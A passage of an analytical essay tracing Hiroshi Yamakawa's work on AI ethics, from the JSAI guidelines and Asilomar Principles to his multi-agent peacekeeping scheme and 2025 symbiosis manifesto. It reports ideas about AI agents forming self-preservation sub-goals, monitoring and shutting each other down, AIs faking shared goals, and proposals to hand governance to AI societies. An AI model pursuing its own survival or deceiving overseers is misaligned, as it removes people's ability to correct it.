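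None of these replies settles who is responsible when an AI breaks the rules. Nishida's comparison comes closest, but a company can own property and pay damages, and its directors can go to prison. An AI would need equivalents before its legal standing could help a victim. Hase later added a sensible condition, that an AI unable to explain itself could hardly become a member of society. Matsuo's defence is honest, but it makes Article 9 a topic for discussion in a list of rules of conduct.

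### Should engineers build whatever they can?

Gal then asked the engineers whether they should make a technology if they are able to. Yamakawa answered first and distinguished two properties of AI, generality and autonomy.

He was less worried about generality. He said that AI was becoming more general in stages, and that the effects, good and bad, would mostly be those of existing specialised AI on a gradually larger scale. He saw little need to stress harms that came from generality alone. His message in Nagoya was calmer than the one he had given the Future of Life Institute seven weeks earlier, when he talked about the end of humanity. The two are compatible, because his earlier argument was about how many actors would gain destructive power.

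He saw more danger in autonomy, and explained how that danger could arise from reinforcement learning. A child learns that money is valuable, although it is only a means of getting other things. Reinforcement learning can turn means into ends in the same way, by deriving secondary goals from the main one. A highly autonomous AI would therefore form new goals and intentions as it dealt with the world, even if humans had designed its original goal.

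Yamakawa proposed defences at several points in this process. Developers could install kill-switches at various levels to respond when an AI departed from what they wanted. They would also need ways to detect dangerous secondary goals and, better still, to stop an AI from forming them. Preventing such goals, he said, leads back to the problem in Article 9 of how to give an AI a sense of ethics similar to a human's. He was the only panellist to treat the article as a technical question about training, as his colleagues had mainly discussed law and social status.

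He told Gal that stopping AI development was almost impossible because AI made large profits, companies reinvested them, and effective regulation looked difficult. He said experts should therefore assume that development would continue, and should supply technology that benefited humanity and reduced the risks.

This explains why one engineer's refusal would not stop AI, but it does not show that every engineer should take part or that there is nothing engineers should refuse to build. It also fits poorly with his April prediction of international controls, though he may have expected rules on use to work better than rules on research.

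Satoshi Kurihara of the University of Electro-Communications was blunter. He said that engineers could not claim they would refrain from making something they could make, and Hiromitsu Hattori of Ritsumeikan University agreed. Takeda would build it too, but he suspected that engineers' belief that they were doing good was partly an excuse. He suggested that the next generation of AI researchers might have to assess the social risks of their own results, which was the closest any answer came to a procedure that a society like JSAI could adopt.

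### Was Yamakawa on the committee?

Yamakawa sat on the panel in May 2017, but the evidence suggests that he did not help write the guidelines. The committee's slides of June 2016 list nine members: Matsuo, Nishida, Hori, Takeda, Hase, Hattori, the consultant Makoto Shiono, Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo and the science writer Katsue Nagakura. That September the same nine published *人工知能と倫理* ("Artificial intelligence and ethics") in the society's journal. According to a footnote, all nine were stating views on which the committee had largely agreed. Yamakawa was therefore not a member when the committee presented its draft or when it published the article.

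He was already close to the committee before then. JSAI's *第3回 人工知能学会 倫理委員会* (2016) describes an open session that the committee held in Hakodate on 1 June 2015, with Yamakawa on the panel. He said that the use of AI needed some regulation, while Matsubara and Takeda thought that regulating AI was wrong or impossible. When the organisers then asked what mattered most to the speakers "as ethics committee members", Yamakawa said he wanted to consider how AI could help science ensure humanity's survival.

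The wording of that question is weak evidence that he was a member in 2015. Kurihara, like Yamakawa, was on the 2015 and 2017 panels and is missing from the 2016 list. Gal was on the 2017 panel as a guest, so panelists did not have to be members. Yamakawa could have joined between September 2016 and February 2017, in time for the final revision, but JSAI's reports do not give a date.

The remaining link is the journal Yamakawa edited, whose editorial committee commented on the text. He may well have had a say in those comments, but neither Matsuo's statement nor the report of the May discussion gives their content or the names of the people who wrote them. Article 5 and Article 9 fit his interests, but that is not enough reason to credit him with them.

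The September article also makes it unlikely that the committee simply adopted his views. Most of the committee's experts rejected the idea that AI itself posed a risk. They knew of no workable way to build an AI that improved itself, and they quoted Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars with apparent sympathy. They acknowledged that experts had misjudged technology before, and they found recent research by Google convincing, including work on AI that does not learn to avoid interruption. But they considered the people who use AI a more realistic danger and drafted the code with them in mind. Yamakawa worried about misuse too, but he also thought it was already time to prepare for superintelligence.

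### The Asilomar AI Principles

The Future of Life Institute drew up its principles around a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The organisers compiled a list using dozens of existing documents from around the world. Participants discussed and revised the list, and the institute kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

Five concern research. They cover its goals and funding, its links with policymakers, and cooperation between developers so that nobody cuts corners on safety in order to win a race. Thirteen concern ethics and values, including safety, transparency, privacy, human control, value alignment and shared prosperity. The last five are about longer-term issues, and these are closest to Yamakawa's concerns:

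- **Capability caution:** since experts do not agree, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.
- **Importance:** advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, so people should plan for it with matching care and resources.
- **Risks:** the effort to reduce a risk, especially a catastrophic or existential one, should be in proportion to its expected impact.
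- **Recursive self-improvement:** AI that improves or copies itself in a way that could rapidly increase its quality or quantity must be under strict safety and control measures.
- **Common good:** developers should create superintelligence only to serve widely shared ethical ideals and to benefit all humanity, not one state or organisation.

Under the principle on risks, the work a harm deserves depends on its expected impact, which is its probability multiplied by its size. An unlikely catastrophe can therefore deserve more work than a likely nuisance. Yamakawa had reasoned similarly about superintelligence. The principle on the common good resembles WBAI's aim of making AGI a public good. The principle on self-improvement would apply to the self-copying chess program in the example Yamakawa took from Omohundro.

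Supporters could sign the principles on the institute's website. JSAI's two reports on the May discussion do not record whether Yamakawa did. Signing would have meant publicly agreeing with the principles as aims. It would not have obliged him to stop any research, submit to inspection or follow a particular safety method, nor would it have made him an author. He could have signed without retracting much of what he had said.

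### How the two documents differ

Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute presented the Asilomar Principles by video at the May 2017 discussion. Ema compared them with JSAI's guidelines in her talk, which appears in English in JSAI's *【Report】Open Discussion* (2017). She distinguished the ethics of researchers, the rules and social effects of AI, and AI that itself behaves ethically, and placed the JSAI guidelines mostly in the first category. The Asilomar Principles had a broader readership, including funding agencies and lawyers, and also dealt with AGI.

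JSAI's guidelines never mention AGI or superintelligence. The June draft came a little closer, warning in its preamble that AI's generality and potential autonomy might affect people in areas its developers could not foresee. The final preamble refers to AI with human-like intelligence that learns and acts by itself, but the dangers it names are abuse and misuse. Only Article 9 considers a much more advanced future AI, and it concerns that AI's place in society. The Asilomar Principles contain far more that bears on the risk of extinction.

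The Asilomar Principles contain one sentence on weapons, which says that people should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons but does not call for a ban. JSAI's guidelines have no article on weapons, although Article 2 forbids members to use AI with the intention of harming others, directly or indirectly. Members of the public asked whether the committee had ever discussed military uses. Shiono admitted in May that Japan had almost no debate about autonomous weapons. Gal, who had worked on such weapons during her military service in Israel, said that armies were already using them and that some countries would ignore a ban. Hori said that he would never do military research, but that even a shogi program could help someone plan a battle.

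Neither document had any means of enforcement. JSAI could more easily have created one, because it had members, a journal and conferences, and it could have asked authors to describe the risks of their work. The Future of Life Institute asked much more of researchers about AGI than JSAI did, but it could only publish the names of people who agreed with it.

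## How did he think a society of AI agents could keep the peace?

In the two years after the JSAI guidelines and the Asilomar Principles came out, Yamakawa developed the idea that AI itself could help keep order, first by making some of society's rules and then by settling its disputes.

Yamakawa introduced the first part in *Fundamental consideration on future society with speed tolerances*, presented at JSAI's annual conference in 2018. He argued that faster technology was complicating relations between people and organisations, so society would have to change its rules faster to stay stable. But people have limited time and resources for making decisions together, so he concluded that they would have to let AI decide the rules within a certain range. The design of the AI's value function, the formula it uses to score possible outcomes, would then be critically important.

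Speed is a reason to delegate rule-making to AI, but rules made quickly can still be bad. Society could also slow the technology down, although Yamakawa had said in Nagoya a year earlier that stopping AI was almost impossible. Whoever chose the range and the value function would keep much of the power that the AI was supposed to take over.

### Three conditions

Yamakawa published *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society* in the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* on 22 June 2019. The Dwango laboratory had closed in March, but he still listed Dwango as an affiliation, along with WBAI and RIKEN. Yampolskiy and Duettmann reprinted the paper in *Artificial Superintelligence* (2020) with nine others from the same special issue. In their preface, the editors focused mainly on how the people developing AI could coordinate, while Yamakawa wrote about coordination among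 the AIs themselves.

He started from his earlier argument that more and more people were gaining the power to destroy humanity. The United Nations and international law had helped to keep the peace but had not ended war. He proposed that a society of AI agents, rather like the public AIs of EcSIA, could do better. It would observe what individuals and groups value and provide them with benefits. It would also arbitrate their conflicts on the basis of values common to all humanity, and persuade and educate them. For this to work, he wrote, at least three conditions must hold:

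- The AI system runs continuously and stably.
- It has a way of intervening to keep the peace among humans, based on a common value.
- Human society can agree on at least a minimum common value.

Yamakawa tried to show only that the system could be stable. He did not specify how to intervene, and he suggested the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as a possible common value. Even if his argument succeeds, it shows only that AIs could live in peace with one another.

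He concentrated on stability because humans would be able to control less and less of an AI society as it became faster, and competition among its members could destabilise it, as it does human society. But a stable AI society isn't necessarily safe. If its agents shared a harmful goal, they would pursue it more effectively because they didn't fight each other.

### Robots on an unknown planet

Yamakawa asked his readers to imagine that humans have sent a number of intelligent agents (IAs) to an unknown planet to make it habitable. The agents are AI-controlled machines that can build more of their kind in factories. He chose this science-fiction setting to simplify the structure of human conflict and to keep people's personal histories from biasing their thinking. He also thought all humans could readily agree on the mission, which means the thought experiment avoids the hardest political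 question.

The agents have to be spread out and able to act alone because each has limited processing power and must respond quickly to what happens around it. The environment may also destroy any of them at any time, and a scattered group is more likely to survive.

Sharing scarce resources does not by itself cause conflict. Yamakawa gave the example of a learning program that tests many settings to find which gets the highest score in a game. The settings all need computing time, but this causes no conflict because they have no goals of their own. The agents on the planet do have their own goals, because each breaks the common goal into smaller ones that suit its body, task and surroundings. Yamakawa called each agent's network of sub-goals its local values.

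An agent's local values tend to become fixed. It can't solve the problem it is working on if its sub-goals keep changing, so keeping its sub-goals stable becomes a sub-goal too. Self-preservation becomes another, as it did for the chess AI in his 2015 example. Most sub-goals end when the agent achieves them or finds them impossible, but it seeks survival, resources and knowledge for as long as it exists. So the drift from means to ends that he had described in Nagoya affects a whole society here, although every member started with the same harmless goal.

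### What each agent must believe

For peace to hold, every agent must be able to believe that "all other agents intend socially acceptable goals". A goal is socially acceptable if it contributes to the common goal and does not in practice conflict with any other agent's local values. Even if the agents' goals are compatible, they will have a reason to prepare for a fight unless they are confident of this.

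Yamakawa assumed that the designers had programmed the agents not to lie, pretend or betray. Even so, he saw three obstacles to this confidence.

One is communication, since the links between agents can fail. According to the CAP theorem in computer science, a data store spread over many machines cannot guarantee, during a break in the network, both that every machine has the same current data and that every machine keeps responding. Agents that keep working during a break must therefore accept some delay in learning about each other's goals.

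Agents with different bodies, experience and abilities may also understand the same goal differently. For example, one robot might interpret an order to protect the water supply as guarding a pipe, while another might interpret it as using less water.

The last is computation. An agent has to check its own goals against everyone else's and, if they clash, change its own or ask another agent to change. Yamakawa gave no figures, but a simple count shows how fast the work grows. If n agents have k goals each, the number of pairs of goals belonging to different agents is

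k² × n(n − 1) / 2

If 10 agents have 10 goals each, there are 4,500 pairs of goals from different agents to check. With 1,000 agents, there are almost 50 million. Even checking every pair may not be enough. If three machines each need 40% of the power supply, any two can run at the same time, but all three can't.

Agents that can't check each other's goals will judge each other by how similar they are. Those with the same design and similar surroundings probably have similar goals, so they cooperate easily and form groups. Membership helps each agent survive, so it has a reason to become still more like the others. But a uniform group copes badly when its environment changes, and different groups compete for limited resources. Their members begin to favour their own side and to ignore or block the other. Long before anything like a war, they divert resources from the mission to attack and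 defence.

### The goal management system

Yamakawa proposed a "distributed goal management system", in which the agents coordinate their local values through dialogue. When two agents clash, a third agent estimates how much each sub-goal contributes to the common goal, and both must comply with its ruling. If an agent can't make its own sub-goals consistent with the common goal, another agent works out new ones for it.

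Agents also monitor themselves and one another for sub-goals that could lead to conflict. Because arbitration takes time, the system can suspend a questionable action or temporarily shut an agent down in an emergency. Yamakawa compared this to the safety design of aircraft. The system assigns jobs such as arbitration and monitoring according to how well each agent understands the goals involved.

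Suppose, as an invented example, that one robot melts ice for water and another grows plants for oxygen. They share a power station that supplies 100 units a day. The melting robot needs 70 units and the greenhouse robot needs 60, so they are 30 short. Both jobs serve the mission, but neither robot has information about how much power the other could give up. If the melting robot starts storing power in case of a shortage, the greenhouse robot has reason to do the same, which leaves less power for the work itself.

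Under the management system, a third robot that understands both jobs acts as arbitrator. It finds that the plants will die on less than 55 units a day, but melting the ice can be delayed. It gives the greenhouse 55 units and the melter 45, and allows the melter 14 days for work that would have taken nine. If a dust storm later cuts off the arbitrator and reduces the power supply, an emergency rule makes the melter stop until contact returns.

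The arbitrator can settle this dispute because water and plants both serve one fairly clear goal, a planet where humans can live. If the power station were on Earth, one town might want to keep it open for the jobs while its neighbour wanted to close it because it pollutes the air. Both towns might accept sustainable development as a common value and still disagree about how many jobs clean air is worth. The arbitrator would need an answer to that before it could calculate anything.

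The management system reduces the three obstacles but does not remove them. A robot that has lost contact must still rely on its own judgement or on a rule that may not fit the situation. Choosing capable arbitrators helps with comprehension only if the system can identify which agents are capable. Dividing up the calculations spares each agent from doing them all, but the society still has to do them. Yamakawa acknowledged that many technical problems remained, and he expected solutions to come from multi-agent planning, a field in which researchers had been working on such coordination since the early 1990s.

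### Why humans find it harder

Yamakawa thought biology makes this kind of peace much harder for humans. Death is irreversible, so people cling to life and compete for the resources they need. Even if they could hibernate, they might fear never waking up, or waking to find that society had forgotten them. An agent's software can be stored and restarted later, so the agent has less reason to cling to its existence. Living things also have to breed with others like themselves, which gives them an interest in the survival of their own species, whereas a factory can build agents quite unlike the ones that run it.

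Humans also have trouble knowing what others intend. They judge by appearance and shared experience, so they tend to sympathise with those who resemble them. People can state their goals in language but cannot prove that they are committed to them. Contracts help within a legal system, but countries cannot confirm each other's intentions, which Yamakawa saw as the reason almost every nation has armed forces. He wrote that agents with a common design would not need such suspicion, except in cases of failure or hacking.

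That is a big exception, because if an agent can be hacked, the others again have reason to be suspicious whenever it behaves strangely. Yamakawa's comparison is also uneven, since it is between real humans and machines he assumed to be honest. In his story, the machines split into rival groups much as humans do until the management system stops them. Humans have courts and police for a similar purpose. His case for the machines therefore depends on their goals being much easier to inspect and correct than human ones.

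He nevertheless expected people to come to accept such machines as comrades, just as they had gradually extended the idea of a comrade towards all of humanity. People might raise an AI like a foster child, so that it shared a wide range of their values. Article 9 of the JSAI guidelines had dealt with whether an AI could keep ethical rules, but Yamakawa was now asking whether people could trust its goals.

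In his view, the agents would collect varied plans and choose the one likely to contribute most to the common goal. He saw no point in majority voting among them, because a program can be copied any number of times. He still thought it appropriate to give every human an equal vote, since humans can't copy themselves.

### Problems with the argument

Yamakawa's argument is purely conceptual. He did not build or simulate the management system, although even a simple simulation could have tested parts of it. It might have shown how many agents the system can handle before arbitration becomes too slow, or how much damage a few faulty arbitrators can do.

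He also assumed that agents could read and revise one another's goals. But a trained neural network may contain no list of sub-goals for an arbitrator to inspect. The agent could report its goals, but the report would be reliable only if the agent were honest and understood itself. By assuming good faith, Yamakawa left out one of the most serious dangers of superintelligence, an AI that pretends to share human goals until it is strong enough to abandon them.

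The system also depends heavily on the common value, which determines which local goals are acceptable, who wins each dispute and when to shut an agent down. If it is vague, the arbitrators will effectively make policy. Yamakawa expected that part of the system could begin as conventional AI with human operators. He recognised that the operators would then have to be kept from influencing its rulings arbitrarily, but he did not explain how.

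Yamakawa compared his proposal with the "friendly supersingleton" of the philosopher Émile Torres, a superintelligence to which humanity would give up its right to govern in exchange for security. He considered his own system more feasible because it did not depend on future technology in the same way. It was also harder to destroy because it consisted of many agents. However, spreading a system over many machines does not limit its authority. If humans had to obey its rulings, those who rejected the common value would have nobody else to appeal to.

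### A peace treaty as the common value

Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, proposed answers to the two conditions Yamakawa had left open. They worried that a state might use a superintelligence to fight for world domination, or that the superintelligence might do so on its own behalf. They suggested world peace, established by treaty, as the minimum common value. They chose Article 2 of the UN Charter, which requires member states to refrain from the threat or use of force, as the method of intervention.

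Their treaty would commit states not to declare or wage war on each other and to take complaints to the UN. It would also provide for tracking deaths in armed conflict. They suggested that it take effect once 40 states had ratified it. A separate convention would ban AI cyberweapons and weapons based on AGI or superintelligence.

Peace is a clearer common value than the Sustainable Development Goals, but two countries that claim the same territory may both say they want peace and still disagree about what a just peace would be. Article 2 is also a weak answer to Yamakawa's question about intervention. It prohibits certain acts by states, but an AI system would still need some means of stopping a state that violated it.

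Yamakawa's agents belong to one system whose designers give every agent the same goal. Carayannis and Draper instead described his proposal as relying on relationships between diverse national or regional agents. National AIs would be a much harder case, because their makers might give them incompatible goals from the start.

Carayannis and Draper also raised an objection to built-in values that applies to Yamakawa's plan. They argued that politicians would impose their own vision on their country's superintelligence, whatever its programmers had intended and whichever safeguards they chose. Hasty changes could make its goals incoherent and cause it to distrust the people responsible. Yamakawa had a similar concern about human operators, but he treated it as a problem for the early stages.

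They hoped the treaty itself would influence a superintelligence by showing that peace was an important part of what humanity wanted. Their evidence came from research on why Britain and the United States ratified the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which found that the two countries acted from a mixture of self-interest and concern for how other countries would see them. This makes it plausible that states would sign a peace treaty, but it is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might not care about its reputation.

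Other researchers have since taken up the general problem of governing many AIs. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any one model. They conclude that people must learn to govern these societies and live within them. Their shared interest in AI societies is not evidence that Yamakawa influenced them.

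### From peacekeepers to rulers

After Dwango, Yamakawa continued this work at the University of Tokyo and as a director of the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN). His proposals became more radical. In 2019 he proposed that the AI society support human society, but by 2023 he and Matsuo were proposing that humans hand over control of powerful technology to a society of digital life forms, meaning AI agents that can sustain themselves. In *Life revolution scenario*, they argued that leaving humans in charge would endanger all life on Earth, because humans reproduce without limit and compete for resources.

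They also replaced the common value, proposing the "survival of information" instead of goals that humans could agree on. They took this to be the universal goal of life. They admitted that their argument did not fully prove this, but they saw no promising alternative. On their account, the goal is achieved if information about humans and other life on Earth passes into the future. This could happen without any living humans, so the goal is a poor basis for protecting them. It does fit the personal view Yamakawa had expressed in 2017, that intelligence was worth preserving for its own sake.

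Yamakawa reused the goal management system in a shorter paper on digital life forms. Most of these life forms would lie dormant until society needed them, which would save resources and remove some causes of conflict. But he now doubted that goals set by humans would last, and expected advanced digital life to become more concerned with its own survival. This undermines the 2019 argument, which requires the agents to keep the common goal that humans gave them. A reader on the online forum LessWrong similarly worried that digital beings might gradually lose the values they shared with humans, or sacrifice them under harsh economic competition.

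Yamakawa responded to this doubt by planning for a loss of control. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* outlines a field of study based on the premise that humanity cannot control superintelligence as it wishes. The aim is to find ways to improve people's chances of survival and welfare. The proposal acknowledges that the results might never be needed if someone finds a way to control superintelligence or humanity decides not to build it.

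### The manifesto of 2025

Yamakawa announced *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* on 13 June 2025 at Interop Tokyo, a technology event. Its single sentence calls on humans and AIs to live in symbiosis, protect each other's well-being and avert catastrophic risks. The nine early signatories included Roman Yampolskiy, who had co-edited the 2019 special issue, as well as Hitoshi Matsubara and the novelist Satoshi Hase, who had both taken part in the JSAI debates. Hase had also commented on the 2019 paper before it was published.

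A reader of the online announcement objected that people would have to solve the alignment or control problem before they could coexist as equals with a superintelligence, which would otherwise eventually do something catastrophic. Another reader replied that the manifesto implied spending more on those problems, and that coexistence need not be equal. Yamakawa accepted that humans would have little to offer an all-powerful superintelligence. He said the aim was to find ways for humans to flourish even if control failed, especially if the superintelligence was neither fully aligned nor fully hostile.

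The reply is reasonable, but it makes the manifesto sound more modest than its announcement, which openly advocated "equal coexistence with AI". Preparing for a partly aligned superintelligence makes sense if one is at all likely. Such preparation offers little protection against a hostile superintelligence, so the objection still holds in the worst case.

*The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* summarises four parts of a plan that Yamakawa presented at a public event that July. AIs would develop ethics favourable to humans, and an "AI immune system" would have other AIs monitor and control rogue ones, much as agents monitor each other in the 2019 paper. Humans and AIs would have a treaty for joint defence. Decentralised groups of humans whom the AIs trusted would help lead a transition from human to shared and then to AI-led government. When someone asked what humans could offer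 in return, Yamakawa answered that AIs could learn from the robustness and redundancy that biological societies had developed over a long time. That gives AIs a reason to study living societies, but not necessarily to let humans keep any power.

The speakers also discussed why more people had not signed. Those who expected AI to overtake humans very quickly found symbiosis unrealistic, and employees of AI companies found it hard to endorse publicly because their employers described AI as a tool.

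The plan for AI ethics changed another part of the 2019 scheme, in which human designers gave the agents on the planet their common goal. In *Emergent Machine Ethics*, Yamakawa and Endo (2025) proposed studying how diverse intelligences could themselves form norms for living together, and how people could guide the process. With this approach, nobody has to write down one value for everyone in advance, but humans have less say over the result, and AIs could agree on norms that suit only themselves.

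ALIGN set up an Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter on 1 January 2026, with Yamakawa as chairman. In *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"*, Yamakawa (2026) invited researchers on AI immune systems and emergent machine ethics to join, and wrote that the chapter had yet to work out its mission. Later that month, he and colleagues from Japan, Norway and Britain brought the subject to a workshop at the AAAI conference in Singapore. Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues (2026) described the workshop as, to their knowledge, the first international one to explicitly link emergent machine ethics with formal methods, which use logic and mathematics to specify and check how a system behaves.
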